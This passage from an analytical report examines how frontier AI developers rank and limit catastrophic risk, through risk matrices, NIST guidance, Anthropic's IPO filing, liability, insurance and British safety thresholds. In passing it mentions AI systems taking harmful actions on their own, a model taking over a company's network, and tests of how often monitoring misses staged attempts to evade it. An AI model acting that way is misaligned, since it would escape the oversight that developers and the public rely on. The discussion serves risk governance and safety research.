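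Risks C and D get the same score even though D's expected death toll is ten million times higher. A risk with a likelihood rating of 1 can score at most 5, however many people it would kill, so it always ranks below a 20 per cent chance of minor injuries, which scores 6.

The same flaw distorts decisions about safeguards. Suppose a stockpile of vaccines would cut the deaths in Risk B from a million to a thousand. The score would stay at 5, so the matrix would show no benefit, although the stockpile would prevent about 100 expected deaths a year. Halving the probability of Risk A would prevent only 4.5 injuries, but it would lower that risk's score from 15 to 9.

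### Cox's critique and the replies

The best-known criticism of these grids is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which examines their mathematical properties. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, as with C and D, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher, as with A and B. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples of the second error, involving two fuel-leak hazards and a US military safety standard.

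Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent events tend to be mild and severe ones rare. For example, a matrix might score likelihood and impact from 0 to 1, divide each at 0.5, and colour a risk green if both are low, yellow if one is high and red if both are. Suppose the two scores always add up to 0.75, so that likelier risks are milder. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.35 is green, and its expected loss (likelihood times impact) is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.1 and impact 0.65 is yellow, but its expected loss is only 0.065. Every green risk in this example has a higher expected loss than every yellow one, so a manager would do better by choosing at random than by following the colours. Here the matrix ranks the rare, severe risk too high, so matrices are not always biased against catastrophes.

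Risk matrices, however, can underrate the rarest catastrophes in particular. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a matrix agrees with a numerical ranking. At a minimum, every red risk should have a larger expected loss than every green one. But the lowest-likelihood column extends down to zero, so each of its cells includes risks with almost no expected loss. If any of those cells is red, some negligible risks will outrank larger green ones. A matrix that meets the condition therefore can't rate a pandemic in that column red. Adding columns at the rare end would help, but the last one would always have the same problem.

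Practitioners who defend matrices mostly don't dispute the mathematics, but argue that a matrix gets people in a workshop talking, keeps the meeting on track, and gives different teams a roughly consistent way to set priorities. Some add that critics judge the matrix in isolation, when users also have the discussion and data behind each rating. This is a fair defence of using matrices in workshops, but a weaker one of using them in risk registers, because directors who read the register months later may see only a green cell. Cox noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and recommended using them with caution.

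Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk management software, takes the criticism further. It argues that companies should spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more time mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical controls are reliable. They would then rank the controls instead of the risks. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice suits rare disasters because a developer can often test a safeguard even if it can't estimate how often it will need the safeguard. Companies would still need to rank some risks, since the advice doesn't settle how much to spend on guarding against each disaster.

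### Scales that rise by factors of ten

The simplest repair is to make each step on both scales stand for a factor of ten. The ratings are then exponents, and adding them is the same as multiplying the probability by the loss:

log₁₀(p × L) = log₁₀ p + log₁₀ L

| Risk | Likelihood rating | People harmed, as a rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| C | −4 | 2 | −2 |
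| D | −4 | 9 | 5 |

A sum of 2 means roughly 100 people harmed a year. B now ranks above A, and C and D are seven steps apart. The scale has no top category, so it can also show the benefit of the vaccine stockpile, which would lower B's sum from 2 to −1.

The drawback is that someone has to estimate a number, or at least a power of ten, for events that have never happened. Rounding adds further error, so two risks whose sums differ by one may be in the wrong order. The company also has to decide how many injuries equal one death, a decision that isn't needed with the table because it counts people. The severity bands of Wisakanto and colleagues are close to logarithmic, but they widen from a factor of 20 at the bottom to more than 140 at the top, so the ratings have to be combined using a fixed table instead of simply added.

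A logarithmic scale is also easy to manipulate. A manager who wants B ranked lower can change its likelihood from −4 to −6, which looks like a small correction but divides the probability by a hundred. B's sum then falls to 0, below A's. Nobody could prove the new figure wrong, because the evidence is consistent with both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Entering a range makes this harder to hide. If B's likelihood is between −3 and −5, its sum is between 1 and 3, and readers can see that B's rank above A depends on a guess.

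### Putting the worst outcomes first

Another remedy is to rank risks by severity and use probability only to break ties. This keeps a company from making up a low probability to push a catastrophe down the list, but it also lets absurd scenarios rank near the top. Suppose someone describes a chain of accidents through which a customer service chatbot starts a nuclear war and kills eight billion people, with a yearly chance of one in a quadrillion. The expected toll is less than one death in 100,000 years, yet the chatbot would rank above the pandemic, as would any other invented scenario with a high enough death toll.

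Ranking by expected loss prevents this only if people estimate the probabilities honestly. If the person who invented the chatbot story puts its probability at one in a million, the expected toll rises to 8,000 deaths a year, 80 times that of the pandemic. A team could use such a story to protect its own project, for instance by presenting the project as the only defence against extinction, and to take staff away from work on data leaks.

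A minimum probability would exclude the chatbot scenario, and NIST's guide lets organisations set levels of likelihood that need no further consideration. But nobody can reliably tell one in a million from one in a billion, so the company could also use a minimum to exclude almost any unprecedented disaster. It would be better to require a written explanation of how the model could lead to the harm, with evidence for at least one of the difficult steps, and to let a reviewer outside the team reject or restore scenarios. The pandemic scenario would meet this requirement because developers can test whether a model helps with laboratory work, but the chatbot scenario would not unless someone could show how the chatbot might gain access to a weapon.

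US bank supervisors have adopted a moderate version of this approach. *Super Intelligence*, published on 4 November 2026 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is a framework for examining how banks use AI. It includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that banks classify a use by its potential consequences, how much power to act they give the system, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by the technology's sophistication. A simple program that can start payments might therefore present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

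The OCC's framework mainly covers consequences for the bank and its customers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists customer and financial impact among the framework's factors, along with reversibility, autonomy and dependence on other systems. The OCC places AI within a bank's existing risk categories, such as credit and compliance, and doesn't require a separate AI risk appetite. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards.

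This is sensible for a bank, and the framework does mention monitoring for infrequent events that could cause material harm. But its enterprise framing can miss losses that fall outside the firm. Suppose twenty banks use the same fraud detection model and it blocks legitimate payments at all of them on the same day. Each bank might record a costly day and some angry customers, while unpaid wages and missed deliveries spread through the economy. A bank could note its dependence on the shared model, but its risk register would have no obvious place for the combined loss. A frontier developer that used the same method would miss more, because most victims of a pandemic would be neither its customers nor its shareholders.

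### A separate list, and risks without a rating

A developer can also take catastrophic scenarios off the common register and rank them only against one another. California's law already pushes large developers toward this by requiring a framework specifically for catastrophic risk. With a separate list, a developer doesn't have to rank a pandemic against the hundreds of ordinary problems it can count and fix, and it can assign staff and a budget specifically to pandemic risk.

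The company still has to decide how to divide its money between the two lists. It also needs a rule for which risks go on the catastrophe list, and a rule copied from California's definition would leave out slow damage to a society. Managers may use the list for awkward risks that they review once a year and never fund. If a place on the list guarantees money, it can also attract projects unrelated to catastrophes. Reporting the staff and computing time spent on each list would reveal both problems, but not whether the split was right.

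Some risks can't be ranked yet because nobody can defend a rating for them. Barrett and colleagues suggest tracking these in the risk register anyway. They connect this to the AI RMF's guidance that organisations consider how to track risks for which no good measurements exist.

Leaving an entry unrated causes practical problems. Software that sorts by score will put it at the bottom, and if someone fills the blank with a guess, readers will soon mistake the guess for a finding. Unrated entries also make the list longer, and someone has to review each one. A company could abuse the option by recording loss of control as "not yet measurable" every year and citing the entry as proof that it takes the risk seriously. Its lawyers might prefer to leave the risk off the list, since a written record that the company knew of a danger could be used against it in court.

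A useful entry would therefore state why the rating is missing, name the test or event that could make a rating possible, and set a date by which the owner must report back. Meanwhile, the developer can rate the safeguards, as Wolters Kluwer recommends. For example, it could measure how often its monitoring misses staged attempts to evade it.

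## Deciding how much loss the firm will accept

In the enterprise framing, senior leaders decide how much loss the organisation will accept in pursuit of its objectives, and the staff below them turn that decision into limits they can check. Without those limits, managers couldn't tell from a ranked risk register which risks they may accept.

NIST is revising SP 800-221, its guidance on how to do this. The draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), explains how an organisation can combine the risks of all its technology into one overview for its leaders. NIST published it on 22 October 2026 and is accepting comments until 7 December. The announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), lists AI among the areas the draft covers, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. NIST wants staff to express these risks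 in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks and divide the budget sensibly.

### From appetite to limits

NIST's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2023), which the draft edition would replace, distinguishes risk appetite from risk tolerance. Appetite is the broad amount and type of risk that senior leaders will accept, and tolerance is a specific limit within it. In one of NIST's examples, a university's leaders expect students to lose some laptops but have no appetite for losing sensitive data. They therefore tolerate the loss of up to 10 per cent of the laptops, provided that students are forbidden to store sensitive data on them.

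A frontier developer's board might likewise declare that it has no appetite for helping anyone to kill on a large scale. Its safety team could turn this into a tolerance by requiring that no more than 1 in 1,000 expert attempts to get dangerous biological advice past the model's filters succeed. The team can test that limit, but nobody knows how many expected deaths it corresponds to, so the team can meet the tolerance every month without knowing whether the company is within its appetite. The university would find out within a year or two whether its tolerance for laptops kept it within its own appetite.

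Staff record the risks of each system in a register, and divisions combine these registers and pass them up to the enterprise level. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) ranks risks by exposure, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. Risk officers then put the most important entries into an enterprise risk profile, which the board uses to set priorities and hold managers to account.

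A catastrophic risk can look less serious by the time it reaches a firm's board, even if nobody hides anything. Suppose an engineer writes that a model could help a group start a pandemic that kills a million people. Headquarters needs risks expressed in common units, so the division restates this one as lawsuits, fines and damage to the company's reputation. The board then reads about an improbable legal liability, with no mention of the deaths, and may reasonably rank it below a shortage of chips.

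The 2023 guide makes this more likely for companies than for government. It tells every enterprise to concentrate on the assets that matter most to its mission, but it tells only federal agencies to consider effects on the public as well.

NIST also warns that managers who lose sight of an opportunity may spend too much guarding against its dangers. This is good advice for a shop deciding whether to sell online, because the shop gets both the profits and the losses. But a frontier developer keeps the profits from releasing a model, while people outside the company bear much of the danger.

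### Where the firm's losses stop

Risk capacity, which NIST has updated in the new draft, is the largest loss an organisation could bear and still carry on. Risk appetite should be well below it. A company that could survive a loss of $50 billion might decide to put no more than $5 billion at risk. This limit keeps the company away from ruin but does not account for losses beyond that point. Shareholders in a limited company can usually lose only their shares, so a disaster that destroys the company is financially the same to them whether it kills a thousand people or a billion.

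Expected shortfall, a common measure of tail risk in finance, is the average loss beyond a chosen percentile. At the 99th percentile, it is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of years. A simpler measure gives only the loss at the percentile itself, so it does not show how bad the years beyond it could be.

Suppose a firm with $300 billion to lose faces a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $13 trillion. One in a hundred of its worst 1 per cent of years would then contain the catastrophe. If the others cost $2 billion each on average, the expected shortfall is:

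- for the firm: 0.99 × $2 billion + 0.01 × $300 billion, or about $5 billion;
- for everyone: 0.99 × $2 billion + 0.01 × $13 trillion, or about $132 billion.

If the catastrophe were a hundred times larger, the figure for everyone would rise to about $13 trillion, but the firm's would still be $5 billion. Expected shortfall covers more of the tail than most corporate measures do, but the firm's figure leaves out losses beyond what the firm can pay.

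Expected shortfall is still useful for finding correlated failures. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an error that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the expected shortfall at the 99th percentile is only about $4 million, because more than a few agents rarely fail in the same year. If all the agents share one flaw and fail together, the expected shortfall is $100 million.

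Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve System researchers writing in a personal capacity, prove a general version of this result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their models, when agents are built on the same foundation model, expected shortfall has a minimum that adding more agents cannot lower. Monitoring doesn't lower it either if the harm is irreversible and nobody can review the action in time. Only prevention lowers it, and firms invest too little in prevention because much of the benefit goes to others. The numbers in the models are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption that review comes too late.

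### A precaution worth $650 million or $15 million

The same firm provides an example of how the cap affects a single decision. All figures below are illustrative. The catastrophe would kill a million people, and each death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the value US transport officials use when weighing safety rules. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe.

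| | Society | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $13 trillion | $300 billion |
| Yearly probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss in a year | $1.3 billion | $30 million |
| Value of halving the probability | $650 million | $15 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $200 million | $200 million |
| Gain or loss from buying it | +$450 million | −$185 million |

The precaution costs much less than it is worth to society, but more than it is worth to the firm. The firm's analysts could mean no harm, estimate the probability and the firm's possible losses correctly, and still advise against it.

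Better information would close only part of the gap. On these figures, the precaution is worth its cost to society if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is above 1 in 32,500, but to the firm only if it is above 1 in 750. Between those two probabilities, a firm that considers only its own losses will turn down a precaution that society should want. At 1 in 10,000, the precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had $4 trillion to lose.

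The gap also widens as a firm's value falls. At $30 billion, halving the probability would be worth only $1.5 million to the firm. A struggling developer therefore has less financial reason to be careful, and may also be keener to release a model quickly.

### Extinction as a risk to investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed an S-1 to sell shares to the public. Companies must tell investors in an S-1 what could go wrong, so the filing is a rare public example of a frontier developer describing catastrophe in enterprise terms.

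Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that people inside and outside the company were concerned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company also wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and that AI systems might take harmful actions on their own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage on AI concentrating power and wealth in ways that could "erode trust" and "harm society". The filing therefore covers mass-casualty misuse, loss of control and slow damage to society.

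The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing deals mostly with consequences for the company, describing events that could damage its "reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that a severe incident could affect customers and the public, and expose the company to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. Anthropic also warned that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release for safety reasons and that this could weaken its competitive position, so the filing lists both a catastrophe and the precautions against it as threats to the company.

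*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage that shows how far this translation can go. Anthropic wrote that a flaw in its current models could pass into later ones and compound in ways that would be hard to detect or repair. A safety engineer could see this as a path to loss of control, but the stated consequence for investors is that Anthropic's ability to deploy its most capable models "could be adversely affected".

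The State of AI, a small news site, predicted before the filing that Anthropic would present catastrophe as a regulatory, reputational and liability risk. The prediction was largely right, although Anthropic also explicitly mentioned the danger to humanity.

Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic had said too much or too little about risk in its S-1. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings and reported that the section ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing the danger down quite a lot. He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treated most alignment problems as ordinary.

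Both readings are fair. The language is extreme for a share offering, but mild for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, as Nolan reports. The wording is weak evidence of what Anthropic cares about, because lawyers write these sections largely to protect a company from lawsuits by investors who later lose money. They would probably describe the business consequences first whatever the founders believed.

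### Whether the cap holds in practice

The cap describes a firm that cares only about its own money. Real developers have other reasons to be careful, most obviously their reputation.

Damage to a firm's reputation is already part of the $300 billion, so it can't raise the cap. It can still change the decision, because much smaller accidents also drive customers away. Suppose the illustrative firm has a 1 in 200 yearly chance of a lesser accident that would cost it $100 billion in lost business, an expected loss of $500 million a year. If the $200 million precaution halved both risks, it would be worth $265 million to the firm, so the firm would buy it. Reputation therefore gives the firm a reason to buy precautions that also prevent smaller and likelier accidents, such as better security. It gives much less reason to buy a safeguard that would matter only in a catastrophe, such as a way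 to cut off a model that has taken over the company's network.

Developers also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares a possible AI disaster with the accident at Three Mile Island, which hurt the whole nuclear industry. Each developer pays for its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit to the industry's reputation, so each has a reason to take too few.

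Anthropic's directors have more freedom because the company is a public benefit corporation. They must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, so they could spend $200 million a year to protect strangers without breaching their duty to shareholders. But the law does little to make them do so, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

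Much then depends on who controls the company. According to a news report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), the seven founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on shareholder matters, while a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust will appoint a majority of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Either way, outside investors can't easily force the company to maximise profit.

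The founders have a personal stake that the cap leaves out, since a catastrophe could kill them and their families too. They also say they founded the company for safety reasons, but this motive doesn't always favour caution. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's description of its strategy as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. People who believe this will see a precaution that lets a rival overtake them as partly a safety risk. As Mills reports, Anthropic admits in the filing that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

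The best test so far came on 30 November 2026, a month after the filing, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new one for capabilities research.

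The measures probably cost more than the cap can explain. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to another report that Tsai quotes. If the measures cost even 1 per cent of six weeks' revenue, that would be nearly $80 million, over five times what the illustrative firm would pay each year to halve its risk. Mowshowitz had also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, yet it acted alone. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons, since better security protects its models from theft and a reputation for caution could help it win customers.

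The effect seems to have been small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate covers only timing, so it could miss the benefit of any security and alignment work the company does during the weeks of delay. Still, it suggests that one developer can make a real sacrifice for caution without delaying the danger much.

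So the cap doesn't reliably predict what a developer will do. Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes go beyond its financial interest, but outsiders can't check how far it would go, and the next owner or chief executive may not share its founders' motives.

### Making the firm pay for other people's losses

Lawmakers can also try to change the firm's financial interest, most simply through liability, so that careful behaviour depends less on motives. Under a negligence rule, victims have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody agrees on what that means for a frontier model. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm however careful it was.

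Strict liability would make the illustrative firm's loss more certain, but the public would do no better than in the table, which already assumes that the firm loses everything. Under a negligence rule, the firm might win in court and keep most of its $300 billion. Strict liability would ensure that it is liable for the full $300 billion, but couldn't make it pay the other $12.7 trillion. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof", and a catastrophe would make any developer judgment-proof. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, about 1% of the loss in the example.

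Compulsory insurance adds an insurer's money to the developer's. A law requiring $100 billion of cover would raise the amount available to compensate victims from $300 billion to $400 billion for the illustrative firm, and from $3 billion to $103 billion for a start-up worth $3 billion. The requirement would therefore help victims of small developers most.

Insurance may also make developers more careful. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its customers, charge the riskier ones more, and refuse to cover those that ignore its rules. The drawback is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only when their checks outweigh this effect, and that this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. Unlike customers harmed by a bad product, the victims of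 a pandemic have no contract with the developer that they could cancel.

The usual model is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every US reactor operator must buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators pay into a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any losses above it. Since every operator pays for a serious accident at any one plant, each has a reason to care how well the others run their plants.

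Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes something similar for frontier developers. They would have to insure against catastrophes but not against routine losses. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, owned by its customers. Developers could not rely on an insurer that they alone own, because it would add little outside money or scrutiny. Trout also favours no-fault liability that falls on one party, so that victims know whom to claim from.

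A mutual can make some precautions worthwhile that no member would buy alone. Suppose five developers like the illustrative firm each have a separate 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing the catastrophe, and a $200 million research project would halve that chance at all five. Without a mutual, the project is worth $15 million to each developer, or $75 million in all. If they agree that a catastrophe at any one of them will cost all five everything they have, each catastrophe would cost them $1.5 trillion in total. The project would then be worth $375 million to them together, so they would pay for it. Society would gain $3.25 billion, so the mutual would still reject many useful projects.

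Members might not agree to those terms, because a careful developer would be risking its existence on the conduct of a careless one. They also compete with each other, so they may not want rivals' inspectors to see how they train their models.

More generally, insurers may not know what to demand. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price the risk but never gained the means to check customers' security well enough to improve it. CSIS recommends that NIST run a database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation. Such a database would help mainly with common failures. Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging those customers to tick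 boxes or conceal information.

Another approach is to charge developers a yearly fee equal to the expected loss from possible disasters. Experts would describe a set of hypothetical disasters and estimate the probability and cost of each, as insurers already do for nuclear accidents and terrorism. In the example, the fee would be $1.3 billion. Halving the probability would save the firm $650 million a year, so it would be willing to spend $200 million to do so. The cap would no longer matter, because the firm can afford the yearly fee, though it could never pay the full cost of a disaster.

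If the estimated probability could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the right fee could be anywhere from $130 million to $13 billion. Developers would have a strong reason to argue for the lower figure, though an established one could argue for a high fee that drives smaller rivals out. Officials would also have to measure how much a developer had reduced its risk and lower the fee to match, because a fixed fee would raise money without giving anyone a reason to buy the precaution.

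None of these schemes could compensate the victims of the largest disasters. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The loss in the example is more than 8,000 times as large as that settlement. A fund that collected $1.3 billion a year would have $130 billion after a century, before interest, which is 1 per cent of what it might need.

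Governments would probably pay part of the remaining losses, as they do after earthquakes and banking crises. If developers expect this, they have even less reason to be careful, unless the government charges them for the protection in advance. Compensation would be impossible after extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A fee could still make developers pay for that risk in advance, if officials could defend an estimate of its probability and put a price on everyone's life.

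## Setting a limit on the risk to society

Liability, insurance and fees can make a developer pay for the risk it creates, but they don't determine how much of that risk the public should bear. NIST's AI RMF prescribes no risk tolerance, because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the use and the context. NIST says organisations should follow the limits set by their own law or sector, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where there are none. It concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be usable for AI risks for which nobody knows how to specify a tolerance.

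In the same chapter, however, NIST says that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" when a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, such as when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

People can observe severe harm and can often see it coming, but a risk is harder to observe because NIST defines it partly by probability. NIST's instruction to stop when catastrophic risks are present therefore needs a number, or at least a test, for deciding which probabilities are low enough to accept, and NIST supplies neither. Under a literal reading, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that a model will help to start a pandemic is a catastrophic risk, so every frontier developer should stop today. NIST can't mean this, since it also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive.

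The framework also leaves the decision to the organisation. Two developers could have equally dangerous models and agree that each has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. One might stop while the other releases its model and makes more money, and both could claim to be following the framework.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The Federal Aviation Administration sets that limit, not the manufacturers. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year at exactly this rate would have one such failure every ten years on average.

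A limit for AI would make more sense per year than per request. At a rate of one catastrophe per billion requests, a chatbot that answered 100 million requests a day would cause a catastrophe every ten days on average.

British safety regulators use two limits on risk, which come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Risks below the lower limit are broadly acceptable. Those in between are tolerable if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

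| Risk in one year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The last row comes from *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. It counts eventual deaths from radiation as well as immediate ones.

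The draft states that the framework has no legal status and exists to help inspectors decide where to focus. A plant whose risk is above the upper line may keep running if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk later. Some sites, such as stores of hazardous material, can't reduce their risk by shutting down. ONR also distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People put up with a tolerable risk for its benefits and expect the operator to keep reducing it.

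The legal duty, ALARP, applies at every level of risk. An operator must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, mentions a suggestion that, for risks near the upper line, the cost could reach ten times the benefit before it became grossly disproportionate.

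ALARP would reverse the decision in the last section, where a precaution cost $200 million a year and was worth $650 million to society but only $15 million to the firm. The firm would have to buy it, because the precaution's value under ALARP includes the lives of people outside the firm and isn't reduced by the cap on the firm's losses. If the risk were near the upper line, the firm might have to buy the precaution even at $6.5 billion a year.

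ALARP is harder to apply in a new industry. British nuclear inspectors start from "relevant good practice", meaning standards they already recognise as satisfying the law, and frontier AI has few such standards. Koessler and colleagues also report complaints that the principle is vague and can stifle innovation.

### From 50 deaths to a million

HSE also proposed that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people at a single major site be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts extend this limit to other death tolls with a frequency-number line, which shows the highest tolerable yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people.

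The simplest line is in inverse proportion, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. HSE's guidance on chemical sites assumed a line of this kind. It gives:

F = 1/5,000 × 50/N = 0.01/N

For a million deaths, the limit is one in 100 million a year. A steeper line expresses aversion to large accidents. If the limit falls with the square of the death toll, the formula becomes:

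F = 1/5,000 × (50/N)² = 0.5/N²

| Deaths, at least | Limit in inverse proportion | Limit with aversion to large accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 2 million years |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million years | 1 in 2 trillion years |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion years | 1 in 2 quintillion years |

The first line gives expected deaths the same weight however large the accident. It allows accidents that kill between 100,000 and a million people to cause as many deaths a year, on average, as those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. The steeper line allows the larger accidents to cause only a hundredth as many deaths as the smaller ones.

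There is a reasonable case for the steeper line, because a pandemic that kills a million people at once can also overwhelm the hospitals and supply chains that the survivors need, which a million separate accidents would not do. But money spent on meeting a very strict limit for catastrophes could save more lives elsewhere. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". However, HSE's ALARP guidance notes that research has questioned building aversion to large accidents into the mathematics, and states a preference for using expected deaths.

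The choice of line makes little difference for AI. The hypothetical catastrophe in the last section killed a million people and had a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. That probability is 10,000 times the limit on the gentler line and 200 million times the limit on the steeper one. No developer could show from experience that it met either limit, and a calculated probability that low would be smaller than the chance that the calculation was wrong.

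HSE did not intend its criterion to be extended this far. The criterion came from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those installations just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE warned that the figure might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The limit of one in 100 million is therefore an extrapolation that nobody has adopted as policy, and it depends on the starting point. The nuclear limit for 100 deaths is ten times stricter than the Canvey-based limit for the same number of deaths, and extending it in the same way would allow a million deaths once in a billion years. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

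A sloping line also permits a loss of any size, including human extinction, if it is infrequent enough. HSE believed that society rejects some risks because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Applied strictly, this principle would bring back the problem with NIST's instruction, since nobody can reduce the probability of a pandemic to zero.

The approach in the nuclear draft falls between the two. Operators should show that they have practically eliminated any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release of radioactive material. ONR accepts proof either that the sequence is physically impossible or that safety measures in the design make it extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". A low calculated frequency isn't enough without those measures.

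This is probably also the most sensible way to read NIST's instruction. A non-zero probability would not by itself stop a project, but the developer's confidence would have to rest on more than an estimate. A developer might come close to meeting this standard with a model that never learned the relevant biology. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering the training data can leave a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific subjects. A developer that relies on a filter to stop a model from revealing biology it has learned would be much further from the standard. Nobody yet knows what a convincing demonstration of safety would look like for loss of control.

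### Limits on capability

Frontier developers mostly set capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, for example to one death per million people a year, so it belongs to the harm-based framing. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer commits to added safeguards. It belongs to the hazard-based framing because it applies to the source of the danger. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* also defines a red line, which is a capability that no safeguard would make acceptable.

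The main argument for capability thresholds is that developers can test whether a model has reached them. A company can find out within weeks or months whether its model helps volunteers complete a laboratory procedure, but it can't find out the probability of a pandemic. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A risk threshold also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which critics will struggle to prove wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of the calculation to a different assessor, which would make the final estimate harder to manipulate.

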